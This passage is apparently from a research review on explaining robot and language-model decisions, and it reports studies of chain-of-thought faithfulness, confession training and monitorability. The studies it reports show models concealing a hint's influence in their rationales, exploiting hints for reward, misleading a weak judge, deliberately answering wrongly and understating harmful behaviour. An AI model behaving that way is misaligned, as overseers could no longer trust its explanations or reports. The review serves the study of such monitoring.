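| Monday, lobby | 99% | 15% | 100% | 15% |

The first two rows show which requirement is in doubt on each day. Comparing Monday's two routes also helps to explain the robot's choice. If the robot takes the route with the best chance of meeting every requirement, removing R2 would make it switch to the lobby, which would then have a 99% chance against 72% for the service corridor. Removing R1 would leave it in the service corridor. A reader can run the counterfactual test by crossing out a column, as long as the robot does choose by these numbers.

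Breaches are rarely independent. A robot that waits for people to pass keeps its distance but is more likely to miss its deadline. If two requirements each have an 80% chance of being met, multiplying gives a 64% chance of meeting both, but the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is safer to simulate many possible trips and count how often each requirement holds and how often they all do. The predictive monitors that generate possible futures for a margin could supply those trips.

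Each column also needs its own calibration, because the overall 70% could be right even if the robot swapped the chances for R1 and R2. Calibration is hardest to check for rare breaches. A robot that breaks R2 on 3% of its trips has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trips without breaking it, so even a fairly long trial could wrongly suggest that it never does.

### When people see the machine's confidence

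*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) studied how confidence scores affect people's reliance on a model. Participants predicted whether someone's income was above a certain level, with advice from a model. Those who saw the model's confidence followed its advice more when confidence was high than when it was low, as designers hope, but their final decisions were not more accurate. The paper suggests that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so that they can correct its mistakes. Showing how much each personal attribute contributed to the prediction did not improve people's reliance in the same way.

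The nurse often has such knowledge. She may know that a meeting is about to end and fill the corridor, or that this delivery can wait. A single score doesn't let her use either fact, because she can't tell whether the robot has already allowed for the crowd or whether its doubt is about the deadline. This is a reason to give her separate probabilities, though it would take an experiment to show that nurses decide better with them.

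### Saliency maps against reward bars

The closest experiment to a comparison of saliency maps with requirement-based explanation tested reward decomposition, which splits an agent's predicted reward into parts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people without AI training a war game in which an agent had to attack one of the objects on a map. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for six parts of the predicted reward, such as damage to friendly forts, and a third saw both. The control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score.

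At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (*p* = 0.005).

Reward bars may still be useful alone. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had not (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086). These maps were better than most saliency maps, since they were made by altering meaningful properties of whole objects and there was a separate set for every reward bar.

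Saliency maps and reward bars helped people notice different things. The agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for attacking friends, even though it attacked them only when it had no other option. These predictions were left over from training, when it sometimes acted at random. Only eight participants spotted this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. Everyone who saw only reward bars wrongly predicted one decision that depended on the agent's own health, apparently because the bars didn't show how much its health mattered.

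Showing people both explanations also had drawbacks. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. People with both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. People with reward bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than people with saliency maps alone, according to the longer 2020 paper on the same experiment. A hospital robot that showed both explanations for every decision would probably overload its operator, even if the combination were the best way to teach someone how the robot works.

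### Guessing what Ms. Pacman wants

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked a question closer to the nurse's in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the maze game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then saw explanations of single moments in the game and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

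| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| a video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| a sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| a saliency map | 22.5% |

With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every one of the four goals. People could see which parts of the maze had influenced the agent, but they seem to have assumed it cared about those parts for the same reasons they would. Even when they felt confident or very confident about a map, they were right 23.9% of the time. With the forecast of rewards, people did little better than chance except on the agent whose goal was to die, which they could infer from the negative numbers. The forecast showed the amounts and timing of rewards but not what they were for, so it isn't a test of reward decomposition.

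The poor result may be partly due to the particular map used, which came from a method called SARFA. Zuo and colleagues also tested SARFA on a different Ms. Pacman agent. When they kept only the parts of the image that SARFA marked as important, that agent chose the same action 42% of the time, compared with 99% for their own maps. A more faithful map might help people more, but they would still have to infer the goal. More than 89% of the 63 participants in Zuo and colleagues' own study found the maps helpful, but the study didn't measure what they had understood, so it doesn't settle whether more faithful maps help people more. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

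### When the explanation names the priorities

Reward decomposition does better when people have to work out an agent's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues tested this in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), with 127 people who judged agents driving on a simulated motorway and 159 who judged agents playing Ms. Pacman. For each pair of possible priorities, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent preferred.

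Only some participants saw reward bars. The researchers also varied which moments people saw. Half saw moments when the choice of action mattered most, which a program called HIGHLIGHTS picked by measuring the gap between the agent's predictions for its best action and a worse one. The rest saw moments drawn at random.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. The selected moments helped only in Ms. Pacman, and adding them to the reward bars did not significantly improve answers further overall. The selected moments may help when priorities are close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars with random moments, 26% for selected moments alone and 18% for random moments alone. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap. People with reward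 bars gave better answers than people who watched videos of the selected moments, but were no more satisfied.

The task favoured reward bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. The bars named the priorities that people had to rank, so part of the job was to find the longest bar. Requirement-based explanations are also meant to help by naming priorities, and the result suggests that people understand a machine's priorities better when the explanation names them. It doesn't show that they could use the names to predict behaviour in a new situation or correct a fault.

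### How far a reward part is from a requirement

The designer usually chooses the parts of a reward, and the participants in these experiments had no say in the choice. Septon and colleagues propose that future systems get the parts from users, which would make the two methods more alike, though other differences would remain.

A requirement has a limit, so R2 is met at 1.0 m and broken at 0.9 m, while a part of the reward only adds to a total or subtracts from it. If the distance part favours the service corridor by 4 points, the nurse can't tell whether the robot will stay a metre from everybody there, and enough points for speed could make it breach R2. The points are also predictions about the rest of the trip, and training can distort them, as it did for the agent that predicted it would attack its friends. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, the method that left the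 grid-world agent walking into a wall, so their bars may be wrong about what will happen next even though they add up to the totals that decide the agent's action.

The size of a reward also doesn't show how much it influences behaviour. Septon and colleagues' Ms. Pacman agent earned 1 point for an ordinary pill and at least 20 for a ghost, but with these rewards unchanged it concentrated on the pills because the maze was full of them. To produce an agent that preferred ghosts, they had to change the weights and train another one, whereas the nurse can change her one-metre requirement between two deliveries.

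## Can a written rationale be trusted when it names a rule?

Reward bars can show only the parts of a reward that a designer separated before training. In a free-text rationale, a language model can quote any rule the nurse has stated to explain almost any decision, even when the rule had no influence on it.

Suppose the hospital starts using a language model as a dispatcher. It reads delivery requests and a written policy, then decides where the robot goes first. Rule 4 of the policy is "The medicine due soonest goes first." Ward 5 asks for antibiotics due at 3:10. A minute later, Ward 6 asks for painkillers due at 3:00 and adds that Dr Hall wants them quickly. The dispatcher sends the robot to Ward 6 and writes, "Ward 6 goes first because rule 4 gives priority to the medicine due soonest."

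The policy contains this rule, and the decision complies with it. But suppose the dispatcher normally serves requests in order of arrival and makes exceptions when a request mentions a doctor. In that case, it would have sent the robot to Ward 5 without the remark about Dr Hall. The rationale then gives the wrong reason, and the nurse can't discover this by reading the rationale.

### How the text can differ from the decision

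A language model produces text one token at a time, computing each token from all the text so far. The reader sees the tokens but not the computation. If the dispatcher decides first and explains afterwards, its explanation is text that plausibly follows such a decision. The policy is part of its input, so a mention of rule 4 is plausible whether or not that rule led to the decision.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from it. But the answer may also be fixed before the model writes anything, so that the text only leads up to it. Training often rewards only the final answer, in which case it does not favour text that names the real cause of that answer.

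### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features systematically changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them, according to the summary by Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Later researchers turned this into a standard test:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
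2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the rationales in those cases acknowledge the hint.

A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Rationales that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are no sign of faithfulness. In another experiment, training made models exploit hints more often to earn reward, but they still acknowledged those hints less than 2% of the time.

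Young repeated the main test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the rationales for those answers acknowledged the hints. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. The rate therefore depends on the hints as well as the model, so an operator can't use a single figure to judge how far to trust a given model.

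Young scored the rationales in two ways. The first method searched for words associated with the hint, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. In the second, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer.

| Hint | Word search first | Judged to depend on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "you gave this answer before" | 68.6% | 35.5% |
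| a professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| an answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| the answer the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| an answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion had changed the answer in every case in its row. The gap between the two figures suggests that many rationales mention the professor but present the answer as independent of that opinion. The dispatcher could do the same by writing, "I note Dr Hall's request, but rule 4 settles the matter." Searching rationales for the name of a rule or a hint will not detect this.

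Operators usually read the final answer, where acknowledgements are less common than in the chain of thought. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

The test also examines only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A similar test of rule 4 would give full marks to a dispatcher that ended every message with "as rule 4 requires". The test with planted rules for robots detects this problem because it also counts cases in which the rule changed nothing.

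### Does leaving out the hint make a rationale false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the standard test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network spreads its computation over many layers, and a few sentences can't include everything that affected the result. On three small models, the test labelled at least 80% of the rationales unfaithful. They then examined those rationales in other ways.

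One was to replace the whole rationale with three dots. If the answer changed, the rationale had contributed to it. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Another was to sample 128 rationales for each question and ask how likely it was that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. If *n* of the samples switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, this probability is

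1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With a professor's opinion as the hint, one model came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the others stayed below 0.5. With hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions of the professor are a matter of selection.

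The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks because the nurse reads only one rationale, not 16. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its rationales for each question, at least one of 16 samples would mention it about 89% of the time.

Their argument about causes is stronger. A hint can affect the answer through the rationale even if the rationale doesn't mention the hint. Dr Hall's remark might lead the dispatcher to write that the painkillers are urgent, and that sentence might then lead it to choose Ward 6. The rationale would then have helped cause the decision, even though it leaves out the remark that prompted it.

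So an omission doesn't prove that a model made up its rationale, but it can still defeat the purpose of a requirement-based explanation. If the nurse wants the dispatcher to ignore doctors' names, she needs a rationale that mentions that one of them affected the order.

### Models that need to write less

A chain of thought is most informative when the model couldn't have solved the problem without writing it, which is true of fewer and fewer problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best model the institute had tested before managed problems of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, estimates that the model succeeds half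 the time on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The same team's median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

A person can work out which of two medicines is due first in a few seconds. A model like this could choose a ward without writing out any reasoning, so a correct argument from rule 4 is weak evidence that the argument produced the choice.

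OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture also help. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability, which is how well a model can change its written reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this and that controllability fell quickly with more post-training, the training that follows the initial stage. The later result makes that earlier finding look less reassuring.

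In AISI's tests, too, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网科技 notes, those models were explicitly instructed to do this, and the institute gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Both organisations are mainly interested in monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing, particularly when it does something harmful. A rationale can help with this even when it misstates the reason for a particular choice. But the trend is unfavourable both for monitoring models and for explaining their choices. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*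 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

### What a cited rule lets the reader check

The dispatcher cited "Rule 4", so the nurse can check the rationale against a particular sentence in the policy. She would have had nothing to check if the dispatcher had written "I weighed the needs of both wards". The citation can still be wrong in different ways, some of which take more work to find than others.

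| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| misquoted | The rationale says that rule 4 puts painkillers first. | Read the policy. |
| misapplied | The dispatcher cites rule 4, but the other ward's medicine was due sooner. | Compare the rule with the requests. |
| beside the point | The order complies with rule 4, but Dr Hall's name decided it. | Change the request or the rule and run the dispatcher again. |

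The nurse can find the first two faults by reading the policy and the two requests, without knowing anything about language models. This is an advantage over a vague rationale. The last fault doesn't show in those documents, so finding it takes an experiment. How hard the experiment is depends mostly on whether the rule is in the model's input or in its training.

### Rules learned in training

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced by Guan and colleagues, trains a model to reason about its developer's written policies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the general method. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policies, then writes a response and a chain of thought that applies those policies. These examples are then used to train the same model or another one. The trained model should be able to identify the relevant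 policies and reason about them without their full text in its input.

A model that works this way cites rules from memory, so it may misquote them. Readers need the original text to check a quotation, but *STAR-1* (2025) criticises earlier work in this area for not providing the policies that models should refer to. It supplies its own policies, one for each of eight categories of safety risk, and each states an objective and rules for handling requests in that category.

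Safety scores don't measure whether the citations are right. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, for instance, compares the models that write the training examples by how many harmful responses they produce. A model that refused 95 of 100 harmful requests but cited an irrelevant rule in 20 of its refusals would score 95%, the same as if all its citations were correct. The paper also attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, which suggests that tendencies the model had before it learned the policies can still affect what it does after training.

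Following a rule and being able to state it are also different abilities. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to avoid certain ingredients. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the average number of constraints it named when asked to list them fell from 0.48 out of 5 to 0.16. The loss was specific to listing constraints on request, since the model's self-reports were still better than a probe of its internal activity at predicting which ingredients it would avoid.

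Models also answer general questions about their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models in the abstract and asked how they would act. The models' direct answers correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, rising to 0.22 when they were asked to compare two situations. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, though most of the understatement disappeared when they were asked about AI assistants in general. The paper suggests that the answers' slight predictive value came from knowledge of assistants in general, not of the model itself. The dispatcher's statement that it always follows rule 4 should therefore be given very little weight until somebody has checked its decisions.

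### Policies that the operator supplies

An operator can also give a model the rules as part of its input. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which operators can run on their own computers, classify text according to a policy the operator writes. Their output can include a verdict and a rationale.

The hospital could use such a classifier to screen requests before they reach the dispatcher. Suppose its policy has a rule against sending controlled drugs by robot, and the classifier rejects a request for morphine and cites that rule. A simple program can check for misquotation by searching the policy for the quoted words. Checking whether the rule was misapplied takes more judgement, but the nurse has both the rule and the request.

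She can also test whether the rule decided the verdict by editing the policy and resubmitting the request. If she deletes the rule and the classifier still rejects the morphine, another rule may forbid it, or the model may have learned in training to reject requests involving drugs. A better test is to reverse the rule, so that the policy explicitly allows controlled drugs in the robot's locked drawer. If the classifier still rejects the request, it is not applying her policy. Testing a rule learned in training this way would require retraining the model.

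A benchmark that compares verdicts with the right answers wouldn't reveal this problem. If the original policy rejects morphine and the model would reject it out of habit anyway, the verdict is correct and the rationale cites a real rule that applies. The hospital would discover the problem only when it changed the policy.

### Reports on each instruction

In 2025, OpenAI introduced a different kind of statement, called a "confession", in which a model reports on its own answer after giving it. As Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, the model first lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, and says whether its answer met each one and why. It then lists uncertainties and conflicts, including judgement calls it had to make.

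In one example, a user asks for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. According to the report, the letter describes the sport as requested but misses the required word counts. Anyone can check this by counting, and the opening line has 11 words in the published English translation.

During training, the report earns a reward only for honesty, and admitting misbehaviour doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. Barak and colleagues argue that this makes honesty the easiest strategy. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance, so cheating earns more on average. A false report might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest report that points to the cheating is easy to write and verify. If the judge accepts honest reports more than half the time,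 they earn more on average than false ones.

One test of this used the word-count task and a judge model that was bad at counting. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing answers that broke the rule, because the model learned to produce answers that misled the judge. The same weak judge graded the model's self-reports, yet their accuracy on broken rules rose to nearly 100%. This is good evidence that training can improve self-reports even when it makes the answers worse, at least for rules as clear as a word count.

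Barak and colleagues also compared the model's reports before and after a newer version of the training, using tests unlike those in the training. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it was significantly more likely to connect the misbehaviour to a specific failed objective instead of saying that it was unsure. Training made little difference to reports on good behaviour, because most were already correct.

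Reports are less dependable when the model has misunderstood something. The researchers found that models failed to report breaches caused by confusion more often than intentional ones. If the dispatcher reads "due soonest" as "requested soonest", it will serve Ward 5 first and may honestly report that it complied with rule 4. The model also draws up the list of objectives, so a rule it has overlooked may be missing from the report. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the rigid format may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

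Even an accurate report of compliance may not give the reason for the behaviour. In one test, models might deliberately give wrong answers to avoid a consequence described in their instructions. Their reports on this test seemed to get worse with training. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model reported giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Likewise, the dispatcher could truthfully report that it had complied with rule 4 without mentioning Dr Hall.

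Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the chain of thought, the report, or both, and measured how well it detected various properties of the behaviour, including, in some tests, whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. The monitor often did worse with the report than with the chain of thought, though in some cases the report helped. This is unsurprising, since the reports are about broken rules rather than what influenced the answer. However, the reports also work for models that write no chain of thought, so they may become more valuable if chains of thought become less informative.

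### Letting a program apply the rule

The hospital doesn't need the language model to make the decision when the rule is as simple as rule 4. Young describes an earlier method, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a small program, and running the program gives the answer. The dispatcher could extract each medicine's due time and pass the times to a program that sorts them. Rule 4 would then be the reason for the order, and Dr Hall's name could affect the order only by changing the due times the model extracted. The nurse could check those times against the requests.

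The method works only for rules that people can turn into a computation. A rule such as "Use good judgement when a patient is in distress" would still leave the decision to the language model, and its reasons would still be uncertain. For rules that a planner can apply, the language model's role can be limited to putting the planner's explanation into words.

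## Do people plan and judge plans better with these explanations?

A planner's explanation can name exactly the right requirements without helping the reader do her job any better. Researchers have tested whether such explanations help people choose a plan when none meets every requirement, and whether they help people judge if a machine's plan suits a given set of priorities. The experiments in this section took place online, with no robot present.

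### Choosing what to give up

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, gave people three planning problems in which some requirements conflicted.

| Problem | What is scarce | Requirements | Conflict sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport: two trucks deliver five packages | fuel | 15 | 37 |
| Parent's Afternoon: a parent fits in errands and drives the family around | time | 13 | 25 |
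| Rovers: a Mars rover collects and uploads data | energy and time | 14 | 102 |

In the family problem, for example, the requirements included taking a friend to the sports centre and doing the shopping before sports. Each requirement was worth a fixed number of points, and participants had up to 30 minutes to find the highest-scoring plan they could. They earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that grew with the value of their best plan.

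Participants worked in rounds, using a tool described in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020). They ticked the requirements they wanted to insist on, and the planner looked for a plan that met those requirements. It did not take the points into account. One group could then ask why the plan missed a particular requirement, or why there was no plan. The program used the conflict sets to answer. The control group had the same planner but could not ask questions.

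On average, people with explanations had better plans in all three problems throughout the 30 minutes, but the difference in average plan value was not always statistically significant.

| Problem | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's Afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The gain was significant throughout the family problem and from 15 minutes on in the transport problem. In the rover problem, people with explanations started faster, but people without them caught up. The paper shows the size of the gains only as curves on a graph, so it's hard to tell exactly how much the explanations helped.

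Eifler and colleagues attribute the rover result to the difficulty of the problem, which has the most conflict sets and combines two kinds of shortage. People who had used the tool on an earlier problem tended to do better on this one than newcomers. Among these experienced users, explanations seemed to help more than in the whole sample, but their effect was still not significant (*p* = 0.40 after 30 minutes).

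Participants rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three problems, including the rover problem. If the researchers had relied on these ratings alone, they would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well in each.

The three results are also less independent than they seem, because many people worked on more than one problem and stayed in the same group each time. The paper describes 100 people per problem, but there were 195 individuals in total. If one group happened to have better planners, it could have had that advantage on more than one problem.

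### The people who never asked

The researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups, which should make the groups alike apart from the explanations. They then removed anyone from the explanation group who asked no questions. They could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no way to ask questions.

Eifler's thesis reports that the researchers removed 16 of the 66 people with explanations and 2 of the 52 without in the transport problem. In the family problem, they removed 11 of the 81 people with explanations and 2 of the 52 without, which left 70 and 50. Some of these people may have failed other checks. But *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the study with 20 people per group, in which all 11 people removed from the explanation group had asked no questions.

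If recruits who never ask questions are excluded only from the explanation group, the groups' scores could differ even if the explanations were worthless. Suppose a quarter of all recruits make little effort, never ask questions and collect 50% of the available points, while the rest collect 80%. The control group keeps the low-effort recruits and averages 72.5%. The explanation group loses them and averages 80%, a gain of 7.5 percentage points from the exclusions alone.

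Removing the people who never asked could also bias the result the other way, hiding some of the benefit, if they were so good at the problem that they needed no help. They knew how to ask, because everyone in the explanation group had to ask at least one question in a practice problem. One participant in the earlier version avoided questions on purpose, explaining that they were "not a person who would like to ask questions", which suggests neither laziness nor unusual skill.

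The transport result is the hardest to interpret. More people in the explanation group kept working for up to 15 minutes, which is about when the difference between the groups became significant. The explanations may have given them a reason to continue, or the exclusions may have removed people from that group who would have given up early, while similar people stayed in the control group and lowered its average.

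The family result looks more robust. The difference there also appeared among people who had returned from the transport problem (*p* = 0.04 for the averages after 30 minutes), and the researchers removed none of them. However, those with explanations had presumably passed the same filter the first time, so it still affects the comparison.

A safer analysis would keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the explanations. Medical researchers do this with patients who stop taking a drug. The result would also be more useful in practice, because a hospital that adds explanations to its planning software will have staff who ignore them, as about a quarter of the newcomers in this study did.

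### Judging a plan against given priorities

Often the person in charge only has to decide whether to accept a plan, not choose one. Sukkerd and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to carry a package through a building. Each participant received a list of prices representing a user's priorities, such as $1 for every second of travel, and others for collisions and for intruding on people. Participants then judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices.

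In half of the questions, the robot had planned with priorities that differed from the participant's. Everyone saw the route on a map, along with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty people also saw one to three alternative routes, with the gains and losses of each and a statement that the gains were not worth the losses. The other 49 did not. The researchers had removed seven people who failed checks of their understanding of the task, which were the same for both groups.

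Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. People without explanations were already right well over a quarter of the time, and 3.8 times that rate would be more than 100%, so Sukkerd and colleagues are speaking loosely when they say in their discussion that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct.

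The published coefficients can be turned into probabilities. Let *E* be 1 for someone with explanations and 0 otherwise, and let *M* be 1 if the robot's priorities differ from the participant's and 0 if they match. For a typical participant and question, the logarithm of the odds is

*L* = 0.75 + 1.34*E* − 1.01*M*,

and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)).

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
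|---|---|---|
| The plan fits the priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The plan does not fit | 44% | 75% |

So explanations made people about 1.3 times as likely to be right when the plan was suitable and 1.7 times as likely when it wasn't. These are still large gains, and the second matters more to an operator, who needs to notice when the robot is following the wrong priorities.

Without explanations, people spotted an unsuitable plan less than half the time. They tended to accept whatever the robot proposed, much as Siu and colleagues' participants tended to call a set of formal constraints valid. Their confidence averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether or not the plan suited them. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points, which would be a worry if accuracy had not risen too.

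It is less clear which part of the explanation helped. The nurse gave less weight to avoiding the ward corridor than her delivery robot did. She could tell that she would prefer the other route by doing simple arithmetic with the robot's figures, without having to understand its reasoning.

All participants could do the same sum and had passed a test of applying prices to plans, but those without explanations had to find the alternatives on the map themselves. The result is therefore good evidence that people judge a plan better when they can see what else was possible. Testing whether the robot's stated reason adds anything would require a third group that saw the alternatives and their figures without the reason.

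Even with explanations, people misjudged about a quarter of the unsuitable plans. One possible cause is that the program chooses its alternatives using the robot's own weights for the other objectives, so those alternatives may not include the route that would suit the participant best.

### Conversation, charts and example plans

Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of asking about the same conflict sets. One group of 65 people chose questions from a fixed list and read answers built from templates. Another 66 could type questions to a language model or click on ones it suggested, and the model put the answers into ordinary prose.

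Both groups had 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 19 activities, with a best possible score of 27. The language-model group averaged 20.8 and the template group 20.5. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second found the best plan. A rough 95% interval for the difference in average scores runs from 1.2 points in favour of the template group to 1.8 in favour of the language-model group. A large advantage for the language model is unlikely in this problem, but a modest one is possible.

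The problem is harder than it looks. Participants in the 2022 study often said they started with the requirements worth the most points. The parent's drink with friends is worth 3 points, as much as any activity on the list, but the best plan leaves it out because it conflicts with too much else. Someone who starts with the most valuable activities has to discover this and backtrack.

People rated the conversational version as significantly more helpful than the template version, though they planned about equally well with either. The conversational group asked about 11 questions each, compared with 23 in the template group. But the language model often turned one question into several queries to the conflict algorithms, for an average of about 42 queries per person, so the conversational group received more information with less effort.

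In the language-model group, participants who asked more questions made better plans (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such pattern in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that people benefit more from the conversational version when they engage with it. But keen participants probably ask more questions and plan more carefully, so the correlation doesn't show that the questions improved the plans. This study, too, excluded people who never used the explanations, but it did so in both groups, which is fairer than excluding them from only one.

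Schmalz, Groß and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*, varied the presentation in other ways. They assigned 30 people to each of three versions of the 2022 tool:

- the original, with a planner and a written list of conflict sets;
- the original with a chart in place of the list, showing how many conflict sets each requirement and each pair of requirements belongs to;
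- the written list without the planner.

Without the planner, the program can still check whether a selection of requirements is achievable using only the conflict sets, because a selection is achievable unless it contains an entire conflict set. This check takes a few seconds, whereas computing a plan took 25 seconds on average and sometimes as long as five minutes.

Everyone watched a video, passed a comprehension check and practised on a small problem, then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the three problems in one sitting. Neither change produced a consistent gain or loss. The chart made no measurable difference to the plans, although people who had it rated the answers about why a requirement was not met more highly.

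The paper reports one significant difference in performance, with people doing better with the planner than without it, but it contradicts itself about which problem this was on. The passage with the *p*-values (0.022 and 0.025 after 12 minutes) places the difference in Parent's Afternoon and calls it the only significant one. The summary of the results and the discussion place it in Transport, and the discussion also explains why Transport in particular might benefit. That explanation is of little use if the difference was actually in Parent's Afternoon.

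The difference may also be a fluke. The researchers made six comparisons, two for each problem. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. Repeating the tests every minute makes a false alarm more likely still.

Schmalz and colleagues go further than their evidence supports when they conclude that example plans offer no advantage to people who already have the conflict sets. With about 28 people per group after exclusions, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation, and it will often miss smaller ones. The only significant result also favoured the version with plans.

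Nobody in this experiment saw a plan. The tool only listed the requirements each plan met, sometimes including a few that the participant had not insisted on. Seeing a route might still help a nurse choose between conflicting requirements, but this experiment did not test that.

### Compared with what?

The control group in the 2022 study had no explanations, so any useful information in the answers to the other group's questions would have given that group an advantage. Sometimes a participant learned only that she could add the requirement she had asked about without giving up any she had insisted on. She could then add it and often gain points without learning anything about conflicts.

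People seem to value this kind of answer. Fouilhé and colleagues' language-model group asked far more "can" questions than any other type. The model often suggested asking whether any other activities could be added while keeping the current ones, and many people did. The answers told them which activities would fit. A control group that received only "yes" or "no" to such questions would show how much of the benefit comes from quickly checking what is possible and how much from the reasons.

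None of the four experiments compared requirement-based explanations with another kind, such as an example of a plan that does what the user suggested. *Why Couldn't You do that?* came closer. About 120 online workers read a conversation about moving a package. Some of the explanations identified an impossible step that every plan would need. Others also described how one particular plan would fail, or went through the failures of three plans. But its hypotheses were about which explanations people preferred. The chat and chart experiments give reason to doubt that preferences would predict performance, because people in both gave some higher ratings to a version that did not clearly improve their plans.

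In a 2026 study, Krarup and colleagues asked people to explain why one plan was better than another. Participants did this by leaving out details of the problem, much like the method of removing parts of a problem until two plans are equally good. This supports the method as a match for how people explain, but doesn't show that its explanations would help them plan.

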